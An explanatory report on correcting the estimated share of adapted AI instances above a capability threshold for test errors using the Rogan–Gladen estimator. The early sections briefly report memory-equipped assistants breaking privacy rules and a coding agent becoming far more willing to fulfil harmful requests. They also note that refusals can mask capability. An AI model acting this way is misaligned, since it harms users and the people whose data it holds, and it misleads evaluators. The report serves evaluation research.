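# Correcting the estimated share of adapted AI instances above a capability threshold for test errors

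## What is measured when a sample of adapted AI instances is tested?

Companies and individuals run many copies of the same AI model, and these copies become different over time. Some owners fine-tune theirs, meaning they train the model further on their own data. Other copies accumulate memories of past work or gain new tools. An evaluator who wants to know how many copies can do a particular task, such as breaking into a computer network unaided, can rarely test them all, so the evaluator tests a sample and reports the percentage that passed. That percentage is usually biased because some capable copies fail and some incapable ones pass. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect blood test to estimate how many people have a disease. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula that corrects for such errors, now known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In principle, it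 also works for copies of an AI model.

An *adapted instance* is one deployed copy of a model together with the fine-tuning, memory and tools that make it differ from other copies. The *fleet* is all the adapted instances that someone wants to make a claim about, such as every copy that one company runs for its customers or every public variant of an open model.

### How copies of one model come to differ

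An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, sorts the parts of an agent that can change into four groups: model weights, memory, tools and skills, and the workflow that determines the order of steps.

Weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Developers who fine-tune a model often leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, called an adapter, so one base model can have many variants. A census in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Continual training keeps changing the weights as new material arrives. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), Yu, Yuan and colleagues had two small models answer medical exam questions and train on their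 correct answers, one subject at a time. Accuracy on earlier subjects declined as training moved on to later ones.

Copies with identical weights can also diverge. An agent with memory stores notes on past tasks and reads some of them back for new tasks, so copies that have served different users work from different notes. Copies can also have different skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Developers have published about two million skills.

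A base model's test result may not apply to every adapted copy, because fine-tuning can change the score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of two base models and found that their harmfulness scores varied with the training data, the length of training and even the random seed, so two copies with nominally identical training could score differently. The direction of the change can also differ between benchmarks. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama-8B model fine-tuned on school mathematics gave harmful answers far less often than the original on one safety benchmark but more often on part of another.

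### What adaptation did to agents with fixed weights

Skills give the cleanest comparison. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills curated by human experts, and a script decided whether each attempt passed. The agents were 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its files and tools. The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains of 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points across combinations.

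On three of the combinations, the agent also had to write its own skills and then work with only those. All three did worse than with no skills, by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. Li and colleagues traced the loss to skills that the agent never opened, the effort spent writing them, and wrong instructions stated with confidence. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness therefore has three copies with the same weights but different pass rates, roughly 35.5% with self-written skills, 46.8% with none and 66.5% with curated skills. Testing only the copy without skills would overestimate the pass rate of the copy with self-written skills by about 11 points and underestimate that of the copy with curated skills by about 20.

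*RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that revise themselves through practice. Four systems, all running the model GLM-5.3-Flash with its weights frozen, worked through scientific data tasks and updated their own memory, code or instructions along the way. Each system practised on six different selections of tasks, which produced 24 evolved versions. The team then compared each one with its starting version on 20 new modelling tasks, with up to three runs per task. Half of the 24 did worse overall than before they practised. About half would do worse by chance if practice had no effect, so this is weak evidence of systematic harm. Still, it gives no support to the assumption that an instance that has learned on the job is at least as capable as its original. Some versions improved in one science and declined in another, and a version could improve overall while doing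 worse on most of the test tasks.

Memory alone can also reduce a capability. Yu and colleagues let agents collect strategy notes on three areas of mathematics, then on geometry, and retested them on 200 problems from each of the first three areas. Average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to new notes crowding out useful old ones. The drop is small and comes from a single random seed, so some of it may be noise. *PATH-Bench* (2026) suggests that the effect of such systems depends on the task, since three memory and skill systems that beat a memory-free agent on a coding benchmark did worse than it on a tool-use benchmark.

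Adaptation changes safety too, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the best-controlled study of this. The researchers built office assistants for a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar, and ran others on real emails from the energy company Enron. On the Enron emails, even the assistant without memory broke more rules over time, as the company neared collapse and its mail grew more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed. They gave the same 40 harmless requests to an assistant whose memory held the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on, and each time to an assistant with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only when the assistant with memory misbehaved, the one without memory did not, and the offending content came from the stored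 notes.

Although nobody was attacking the assistants in the simulated offices, designs that searched their whole history broadly reached violation rates of 30 to 50%. A design that kept only recent exchanges mostly stayed between 10 and 20%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn that the rates hold for their chosen requests, some of which they picked because at least one design had already failed on them, and don't directly measure how often deployed assistants misbehave. In an earlier experiment, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a larger jump in a coding agent that ran on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, where the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after the agent accumulated memory. Changes in an agent's willingness to comply also matter to a capability test, since an instance that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it.

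### The share, the single verdict and the average

Testing the base model once is not enough, so the evaluator needs a measure of the whole fleet. Of the several available, this report concerns the *true share*, the proportion of the fleet that is truly at or above a *capability threshold*. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the true prevalence. The threshold is a level of performance that the evaluator fixes in advance, such as "solves at least half of these 87 tasks". The evaluator must describe the *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, repeated attempts and extra training used to bring out what an instance can do, because an instance that falls short with a plain prompt may reach the threshold with better tools. The evaluator must also give a date, because an agent's behaviour can shift considerably after a few hundred more interactions.

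A fleet's average score can change by a very different amount from the share of its instances above a threshold. The SkillsBench results illustrate this if the 18 combinations are treated as a small fleet, though they are really different models in different harnesses. With curated skills, the average pass rate rose by 16.6 points. The share of combinations above a 50% pass rate rose from 6% (1 of 18) to 61% (11 of 18), and the share above 60% rose from zero to 22%. The average does not depend on the threshold, and a fleet with a modest average may still contain a few very capable instances. For a rule that applies to any copy able to do a certain dangerous thing, the relevant figure is the number of such copies.

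An owner who wants to know whether a particular instance is above the threshold needs the test to be right about that instance. An evaluator who wants to estimate the share can correct the total without finding out which verdicts were wrong, provided they know how often the test errs in each direction. A test too inaccurate to classify a single instance reliably may therefore still be good enough for estimating a share.

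### The test as a diagnostic

Here, a capability test is any procedure that classifies each instance as positive (at or above the threshold) or negative (below it). A classification is correct if it matches the truth, which in practice means the result of a *reference standard*, a more thorough assessment that is too slow or expensive to run on every case. In medicine this might be a biopsy, and for an AI instance it might be several weeks of work by specialists trying to draw the capability out.

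Suppose an evaluator has 100 instances and knows the truth about each. Twenty are above the threshold and 80 are below it.

| | Tests positive | Tests negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly above the threshold** | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| **Truly below the threshold** | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 80 |
| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the probability that an instance truly above the threshold tests positive. Here it is 16 out of 20, or 80%. *Specificity* is the probability that an instance truly below the threshold tests negative, which is 72 out of 80, or 90%. The *apparent share* is the proportion of all instances that test positive. It is 24%, four percentage points above the true share of 20%, because there are eight false positives and only four false negatives. A single positive result may be weak evidence that an instance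 is above the threshold, since eight of the 24 instances that tested positive in the table are below it.

*Youden's J* is a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which in the example is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. It equals the difference between the rates at which capable and incapable instances test positive, here 80% and 10%. A perfect test has a J of 1. A test has a J of 0 if its results carry no information about which instances are capable. This is true of a coin toss and of a test that passes every instance, which has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

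An evaluator in the field sees only the bottom row of the table (24 and 76). The two rows above it come from a *validation study*, which runs the test on instances whose status is already known from the reference standard. Sensitivity is calculated only from the capable instances and specificity only from the incapable ones, so neither depends on how common capable instances are in the group. Evaluators can therefore, under some conditions, measure the error rates in one group and use them in another.

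Al-Tawaha and colleagues published a table of this kind for their own measuring instrument, a language model that judged whether each assistant's reply was unsafe. A human annotator labelled the same replies. Of 855 replies by assistants with memory, the human labelled 177 unsafe. The model flagged 175 of those, along with 112 of the 678 replies that the human considered safe. With the human as the reference standard, sensitivity is 98.9%, specificity 83.5% and J 0.82. The apparent share of unsafe replies is 33.6%, against 20.7% by the human's count. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore describe the violation rates they report as upper bounds. However, their table covers single replies, which a person can label far more quickly than anyone can establish what a whole instance can do.

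### Corrected shares published so far

Nobody appears to have published a corrected share for a fleet of adapted instances. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found none, though a company report or a journal article not posted there could contain one.

The closest case is *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which estimates the share of published agent skills that have security vulnerabilities. An automated classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. On a validation set of 200 skills, it caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and cleared 129 of the 137 harmless ones. With those error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives 26.5%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. But a skill is an add-on that many instances may share, and a vulnerability is a defect in the skill, so the figure does not measure how many agents have a given capability.

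Most other uses of the estimator in AI correct for errors made by language models that grade other models' outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the estimator for this purpose. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a related use, in which GPT-5.4 sorted pairs of items from different reviewers into similar and not similar, with a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94.

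The correction can change a result substantially. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the difference between two conditions was 11.3 percentage points according to an automatic rater, but 3.2 points after correction, with an interval that included zero. The correction can also be unusable. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked the conversations of agents that handle customer transactions. On one data set it flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct. Elsewhere nobody had measured its specificity, so the corrected figures are only rough illustrations.

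## How do test errors distort the measured share, and how is it corrected?

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 adapted instances from a large fleet and tests each one, using a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Unknown to the evaluator, 2% of the fleet is above the threshold, so the sample should contain about 20 capable instances and 980 incapable ones. The test would correctly flag about 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 49 of the 980, giving 65 positives. The raw share would then be 6.5%, more than three times the true share.

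| | Tests positive | Tests negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly above the threshold** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Truly below the threshold** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

These counts are averages over many samples, and the counts in any one sample will vary around them. A larger sample reduces the random variation in the measured share but not its bias. With a million instances, the raw share would still be about 6.5%, because the test's error rates don't depend on the sample size.

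### The apparent share

The positives consist of capable instances that the test catches and incapable instances that it passes by mistake. Adding the two groups gives the apparent share:

apparent share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

In the example, the first term is 0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6% and the second is 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9%. The 0.05 is 1 − specificity, or the *false-positive rate*, which is the probability that an instance truly below the threshold tests positive. Although this rate is only 5%, false positives outnumber true positives about three to one because there are 49 incapable instances for every capable one.

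Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives a simpler form:

apparent share = (1 − specificity) + J × true share

The apparent share rises in a straight line with the true share, from the false-positive rate (here 5%) when no instances are capable to the sensitivity (here 80%) when all are. Each percentage point of true share adds only J points, here 0.75, to the apparent share, so differences between fleets look smaller than they are. If one fleet has a true share of 2% and another has 6%, their apparent shares are 6.5% and 9.5%, and a threefold difference looks like an increase of less than half.

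### What a positive result is worth

Only 16 of the 65 positives in the example are real, which is 25%. Epidemiologists call this proportion the *positive predictive value*, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives its formula. It is the first term of the apparent-share equation divided by the whole:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × true share) ÷ apparent share

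The proportion of positives that are real depends on how common capable instances are, unlike sensitivity and specificity. With the same test, 80% of positives would be real in a fleet where the true share is 20%, but only 3% where it is 0.2%. An owner whose instance tests positive therefore needs some idea of the true share in its fleet to judge how likely the result is to be correct.

A positive result is still informative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that when a test does better than chance, the predictive value of a positive is always higher than the true share. In the example, a positive raises the probability that an instance is capable from 2% to 25%, and a negative lowers it to 0.4% (4 of 935). The result is useful for deciding which instances to assess thoroughly, but it is a poor basis for restricting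 them outright, because restricting every positive would restrict three incapable instances for each capable one.

When capable instances are rare, raising specificity improves the predictive value far more than raising sensitivity. In the example, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% would increase the predictive value only from 25% to 29%, while raising specificity from 95% to 99% would increase it to 62%.

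### Where the two errors cancel

False positives push the apparent share up and false negatives push it down. They cancel when there are equally many of each:

(1 − specificity) × (1 − true share) = (1 − sensitivity) × true share

Solving for the true share gives the crossing point:

crossing point = (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

In the example, the crossing point is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. In a fleet with a true share of 20%, the sample contains 200 capable instances, of which the test misses 40, and 800 incapable ones, of which it passes 40. These errors cancel, so the raw share is exactly right. The raw share is too high when the true share is below 20% and too low when it is above.

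| True share | Apparent share | Error in the raw share (points) | Positives that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | +5.0 | 0% |
| 2% | 6.5% | +4.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 12.5% | +2.5 | 64% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 0 | 80% |
| 50% | 42.5% | −7.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 72.5% | −17.5 | 99% |

The crossing point, where the measured share equals the true share, depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model that marks other models' answers as correct or incorrect with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Its crossing point is 75%, so its raw scores overstate the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is lower. The classifier in *Agent Skills in the Wild* had a crossing point of about 25%, close to its raw share, so the correction barely changed the estimate.

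A small change in specificity can reverse the direction of the error. Bristol Vaccine Centre's software guide *Single test error adjustment* uses the same test as the running example and a true share of 10%, which gives a raw share of 12.5%. If the specificity is 99.5% instead of 95%, the crossing point drops to 2.4% and the raw share to about 8.5%, which is an underestimate. The errors would cancel at a specificity of 97.8%.

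Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, rejected the idea of avoiding the distortion by choosing a pass mark at which false passes and false failures balance. The pass mark that balances them depends on the true share, so one that works for one fleet fails for another with a different share, and the evaluator would have to know that share to set it.

*Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates* (2025) reviewed 314 studies, published in 2022, of the share of people who had antibodies to the COVID-19 virus. About three quarters did not correct for test errors. Of these, 122 reported both the sensitivity and the specificity of the test, which made it possible to estimate the error in their raw figures. The expected error was within one percentage point for 73 of them, since many antibody tests had a specificity above 99%. The worst cases were about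 12 points too low and 7 points too high.

The same review followed a Swiss study that repeatedly gave schoolchildren an antibody test with 94% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity. The test's crossing point is about 12%. In June 2020, when 4.0% of the children tested positive, the raw share was about half a percentage point too high. In November 2021, when 48.5% tested positive, it was more than two points too low. An evaluator who found the raw share accurate enough in an early check would have been wrong to keep relying on it. The same could happen as a capability spreads through a fleet.

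### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The evaluator knows the apparent share and, from a validation study, the two error rates. Only the true share is missing, and rearranging the straight-line form of the equation recovers it. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and dividing by J gives:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) ÷ J

For the example, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 0.015 ÷ 0.75 = 2%, the right answer.

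The divisor is J rather than the sensitivity because the evaluator does not know how many positives are false. If the evaluator knew that 49 of the 65 positives were false, they could divide the remaining 16 by 0.80, since the test catches 80% of capable instances, and get 20. But the number of false positives depends on how many instances are incapable, which is also unknown. The estimator instead subtracts the 50 false positives that would occur if all 1,000 instances were incapable. This is one too many, and dividing the remaining 15 by J, which is 0.75, corrects for it and again gives 20.

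Edwards and colleagues apply the estimator to pregnant women in an East African health survey. Twelve of the 225 who took a rapid HIV test were positive, a raw share of 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected women and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected women, a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated share to 2.4%.

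That correction depends almost entirely on the one false positive among the 32 uninfected women. If she had tested negative, the specificity would have been 100% and the corrected share 5.7%. If one more uninfected woman had tested positive, they would have been 93.8% and −1.0%. Edwards and colleagues calculate a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. When the true share is low, a validation study needs many more than 32 incapable instances.

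Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen derived the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they called the raw frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence. According to Edwards and colleagues, they also held that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity exceeds its false-positive rate. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the formula back further, at least to Gart and Buck in 1966.

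Machine-learning researchers reached the same formula through a different problem. According to *Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016), Hewlett-Packard wanted to know how the mix of its customers' support issues was changing, and Forman, who worked there, realised that this required accurate totals but not a correct classification of each case. He gave the name *quantification* to the task of estimating how many items in a collection belong to a class. He wrote the observed count as true positives plus false positives, expressed each through its rate, and solved for the actual number of positives. He called the result "Adjusted Count", and later writers call it "adjusted classify and count". It is the Rogan–Gladen estimator in different notation.

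Forman also compared the raw and adjusted counts on 21 text-classification tasks. He held the proportion of positives in the test collection at 20% and varied the number of examples used to train the classifier and estimate its error rates. With only 10 positive examples, both methods underestimated the share. As he added examples, the adjusted count converged on 20%, but the raw count never did. The correction therefore needed adequate data on the test's errors, but it removed a bias that better training alone did not.

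### Impossible answers

The formula can give a share below 0 or above 100%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions for a valid proportion: the sensitivity must exceed the false-positive rate, and the raw share must lie between the two. In the running example, the raw share must be from 5% to 80%.

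If 40 of the 1,000 instances test positive, the raw share is 4% and the estimator gives −1.3%, because the false-positive rate alone should have produced about 50 positives. If 850 test positive, the estimator gives 107%, because a test that detects 80% of capable instances should not be positive for 85% of any fleet.

In June 2022, 2,008 of the 2,125 Swiss schoolchildren tested were positive for antibodies. That is 94.5%, slightly more than the test's stated sensitivity of 94%, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator would put the true share at 100.5%. The excess is small enough to be chance, and nearly every child probably had antibodies. The test's sensitivity may also have been slightly higher among these children than the stated figure.

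When J is zero, the apparent share is the same in every fleet, whatever the true share, and the formula fails because it divides by zero. When J is near zero, dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the apparent share. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a J of 0.094, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.247, when the model Mistral Large judged whether another model, Gemma 3 12B, had answered biology questions correctly. Dividing by 0.094 turns a one-point error in the apparent share into an error of more than ten points in the corrected share. In the running example, the same error grows to only 1.3 points.

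The correction formula still works when the true J is negative, meaning that capable instances pass less often than incapable ones. This could happen with a capability test if the most capable instances were also the most likely to refuse the task. Forman noted that reversing such a test's verdicts is possible but unnecessary, because the formula gives the same answer either way. Edwards and colleagues checked this across the whole range of sensitivities and specificities and recovered the true share everywhere except where J was exactly zero. But if the true J is slightly positive and a small validation study happens to estimate it as negative, the corrected share will be badly wrong, and it may still lie between 0 and 100%.

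The usual remedy for an impossible corrected share is to report 0% if it is negative and 100% if it is above 100%. Forman did this, and Flor and colleagues describe it as normal practice. When capable instances are rare, it makes the average estimate too high, because it raises negative estimates to zero and leaves high ones unchanged. Suppose two evaluators each test 200 instances from the fleet in the running example, where 13 positives are expected, and one gets 8 while the other gets 18. The corrected shares are −1.3% and 5.3%, which average to the true 2%. If the first evaluator reports 0%, the average becomes 2.7%. About 16% of samples of this size would give a negative share.

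In simulations reported in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), the truncated estimator overestimated the share when the true share was 5% or less and the specificity 95% or less, a range that includes the running example. Without truncation, the estimator's bias stayed below 0.2 percentage points in every scenario. Anyone averaging or comparing corrected shares from several samples should therefore keep the negative values.

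Truncating negative estimates to 0% can also hide evidence that the evaluator is using the wrong error rates. An estimate of −1.3% from 200 instances can easily arise by chance. But if 5 of 1,000 instances test positive, the estimate is −6%, and the chance of so few positives is negligible if the specificity is 95%. The specificity in this fleet must therefore be much higher than the validation study found. Truncation turns both estimates into 0%, so it is better to print the untruncated figure beside the truncated one.

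Edwards and colleagues write that a set of error rates may be incompatible with an observed share because the knowledge behind the rates is flawed or because the validation data do not carry over to the group being tested. The second problem seems a particular danger for capability tests, because an evaluator may have validated the test on instances that differ from those in the fleet.

The same reasoning lets an evaluator narrow down unknown error rates. Apart from random variation, a better-than-chance test that produces an apparent share of 6.5% must have a specificity of at least 93.5%, since a lower specificity would produce a higher apparent share even if no instances were above the threshold. An evaluator without validation data who tries a range of plausible error rates can therefore drop all specificities below 93.5%. But this check doesn't show which of the remaining rates is correct.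 With an apparent share of 6.5% and a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 94% gives a corrected share of 0.7%, while a specificity of 96% gives 3.3%, almost five times as much.

Flor and colleagues also test a Bayesian method, which represents the true share by a probability distribution limited to the range from 0 to 100% and so can't give an impossible answer. In their simulations, its errors were similar to those of the Rogan–Gladen estimator or slightly smaller. But limiting the range doesn't correct wrong values for the test's error rates, and a result very close to 0% deserves the same suspicion as a negative Rogan–Gladen estimate.

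### When no instance tests positive

For a dangerous capability, the most likely result of a small survey may be that no instance tests positive. The apparent share is then zero, and if the test has no false positives, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is also zero, whatever the sensitivity. But finding no positives among 300 tested instances does not show that no instances in the fleet have the capability.

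The chance of finding no positives in 300 independent tests is (1 − apparent share)³⁰⁰. If the fleet's apparent share were 1%, that chance would be about 5%, so finding no positives puts the apparent share below about 1% at 95% confidence. A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number tested.

Converting this into a limit on the true share requires the sensitivity. If the test never produces false positives, the apparent share is the sensitivity times the true share, so the limit on the true share is 1% divided by the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 80%, the true share is below about 1.25%. At 20%, it is below about 5%, because the test would miss four out of five capable instances. Assuming no false positives is cautious here, because any false positives would account for part of the 1% and lower the limit on the true share. The limit depends heavily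 on the sensitivity, and as the sensitivity approaches zero, the limit rises until it excludes nothing.

Suppose instead that the validation study had put the specificity at 95%, as in the running example. Even if none of the 300 instances were capable, about 15 should have tested positive by mistake. The chance that none did is about one in five million if the mistakes are independent, and the estimated share is −6.7%. Copies of one model may share their mistakes, which would make the result less surprising, but it is more likely that the error rates are wrong. The fleet's instances could pass by mistake much less often than those in the validation study, or a fault in the test, such as a missing tool, could have stopped every instance from passing. Such a fault would also reduce the sensitivity to zero, so the result would give no information about the share of capable instances in the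 fleet.

*Catching One in Five* describes a case in which a quality check found no failures because it missed them. The company Lumivate ran an agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and a language model judged its simulated conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass/fail check flagged none, but people who read the same transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as orders placed without a clear confirmation from the customer. The check's *recall*, another word for sensitivity, was therefore 0 of 23, with an upper limit of about 13% by the rule of three. In another batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring patterns of bad behaviour that reviewers identified, or 22%. Because there were only nine patterns, the interval is wide, from 6% to 55%.

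The language model flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But its scoring sheet had headings only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 went under tone of voice. The company had also not connected the scores to the pass-or-fail verdict. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. The check therefore passed conversations with and without the defects that the reviewers cared about, so its J for those defects was about zero. In an earlier set of 381 conversations it reported 121 failures, all because the agent had returned no response. Correcting that rate for test errors would have shown only how often the software hung, not how often the orders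 were wrong.

The paper concludes that nobody can put a limit on the true defect rate from a silent check without independent human data. This fits the limits of 1.25% and 5% above, which depend on a known sensitivity well above zero. Here the only evidence about sensitivity came from the human reviewers, and it did not rule out zero.

*Catching One in Five* illustrates how large the correction could be when a check does flag something. If the check flags 10% of cases, with a recall between 18% and 22% and a specificity between 95% and 100%, the corrected rate is between 29% and 56%. The specificity is unmeasured, and the paper also warns that the recall is the proportion of recurring *patterns* the check caught, while the estimator needs the proportion of individual faulty *turns* it flags.

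A check's sensitivity to a single faulty turn can be far lower than its sensitivity to a pattern of faults. A check that flags only one faulty turn in 20 may still be almost certain to catch a pattern that recurs in dozens of conversations. The same mismatch can arise when an evaluator tests a fleet of AI instances. Suppose a capable instance succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task, and the evaluator counts it as positive if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the whole test has a sensitivity of 89%, and correcting the share of positive instances with the 20% figure would inflate the estimate more than fourfold.

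## How uncertain is the corrected share?

In the running example, the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives exactly 2% because every count equals its long-run average. Real counts vary because the 1,000 instances are a random draw from the fleet, and the sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% come from a validation study, which is also a sample. The *standard error* measures the resulting uncertainty. It is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth if someone repeated the whole study many times. The usual 95% interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it.

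### Three sources of error

The square of the standard error is the *variance*. Rogan and Gladen derived a formula for it in their 1978 paper, and Edwards and colleagues restate it as the sum of three parts divided by J squared:

variance = (survey part + sensitivity part + specificity part) ÷ J²

- survey part = apparent share × (1 − apparent share) ÷ number of instances surveyed
- sensitivity part = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) × true share² ÷ number of known positives
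- specificity part = specificity × (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)² ÷ number of known negatives

*Known positives* are the validation instances that the reference standard places at or above the threshold, and *known negatives* are those it places below. The parts add up because the formula assumes that the survey and the validation study are independent samples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* states this assumption explicitly. An evaluator who validates the test on some of the surveyed instances needs a different formula.

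Each part depends on how uncertain an input is and how strongly the corrected share responds to it. In the running example, raising the specificity estimate by one percentage point raises the corrected share by about 1.3 points, because the estimator then treats fewer of the positives as false. Raising the sensitivity estimate by one point changes the corrected share by less than 0.03 points, because the fleet has so few capable instances for the test to miss.

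If the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, only the survey part would remain, and the standard error would be 1.0 point. Suppose instead that the rates come from 100 known positives and 200 known negatives. The standard error rises to 2.3 points:

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error from this source alone (points) | Proportion of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,000 instances | 1.0 | 21% |
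| Sensitivity, from 100 known positives | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Specificity, from 200 known negatives | 2.0 | 79% |
| **All three** | **2.3** | **100%** |

The 95% interval runs from −2.4% to 6.4%, so the evaluator can't tell a fleet with no capable instances from one where 1 in 16 is capable. About one in five such studies would produce a negative corrected share.

Testing more instances hardly reduces the uncertainty. Surveying 10,000 instances instead of 1,000 lowers the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.0 points, and surveying the entire fleet would leave it at 2.0, because the error from estimating specificity depends on the number of known negatives, not on the survey. Keeping the survey at 1,000 instances but increasing the known negatives to 2,000 lowers the standard error to 1.2 points.

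The HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues analysed has the same weakness. Its standard error is 3.7 points, and the 225 women surveyed account for only about a fifth of the variance. Nearly all the rest comes from the 32 uninfected women in the validation study. That study would have needed about 130 uninfected women to make the variance from specificity as small as the variance from the survey. The article's sensitivity of 94.1% matches its table, which lists 13 missed infections, but the worked calculation in the text misprints that number as 31.

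Nineteen of the 244 women in that survey refused the test, and they differed from the others in age, education and drinking. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested women who resembled those who refused, which moved the raw share from 5.3% to 5.4% and the corrected share from 2.4% to 2.5%. The standard error stayed at 3.7 points. The three-part formula doesn't apply to weighted data, so they calculated the weighted estimate's standard error with a more general method, the sandwich estimator.

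### Dividing a validation budget

Establishing an instance's true status is expensive, so an evaluator may be able to afford the reference standard for only a fixed number of instances. The formula shows how to divide them. Write the sensitivity part as *a* ÷ (known positives) and the specificity part as *b* ÷ (known negatives), where *a* and *b* stand for everything else in each part. Replacing one known positive with a known negative increases the first by about *a* ÷ (known positives)² and reduces the second by about *b* ÷ (known negatives)². At the best split these two changes are equal, which gives:

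known negatives per known positive = √(*b* ÷ *a*) = [(1 − true share) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity))] ÷ [true share × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity))]

In the running example, the best ratio of known negatives to known positives is (0.98 × 0.218) ÷ (0.02 × 0.4), or about 27. If one kind costs more to establish than the other, the best ratio changes by a factor equal to the square root of their relative cost. For example, it doubles if a known positive costs four times as much as a known negative.

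With a budget of 300, the formula gives 11 known positives and 289 known negatives. This split has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 for the split of 100 and 200. The gain is small, and relying on 11 positives carries several risks.

The recommendation assumes a true share of 2%, but the evaluator doesn't know the true share. If it were 20%, the best ratio would be about two to one, and the study with 11 known positives would have a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.6 for the study with 100. Eleven positives also give an imprecise estimate of the test's sensitivity. If the test catches nine of them, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 98%. This imprecision matters most when the survey finds no positives. With 300 tested instances, the upper limit on the true share is then 1.25% if the sensitivity is 80%, but about 2.1% if it is 48%. Finally, 11 instances can't represent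 many different ways of being capable, and the test may miss some kinds of capable instance more often than others.

A less extreme split gives up very little. With 50 known positives and 250 known negatives, the standard error is 2.1 points.

### Building an interval

A common mistake is to treat the corrected share as if the evaluator had observed it directly. For a corrected share of 2% among 1,000 instances, the ordinary formula for a proportion gives a 95% interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. In the running example, with 100 known positives and 200 known negatives, intervals built this way would have a *coverage* of only about 30%, meaning that they would contain the true share in about 30% of repeated studies instead of 95%. If the evaluator calculated the uncertainty from the survey correctly but treated the error rates as exact, coverage would still be only a little over 60%.

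Flor and colleagues used simulation to measure the coverage of six methods. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each with a random true share between 0 and 100%, a sensitivity and a specificity between 60% and 100%, a survey of 50 to 2,000 individuals, and validation groups of 50 to 5,000. For each scenario they simulated 1,000 complete studies. They discarded 21 studies in which the test appeared no better than chance, which left 999,979 data sets.

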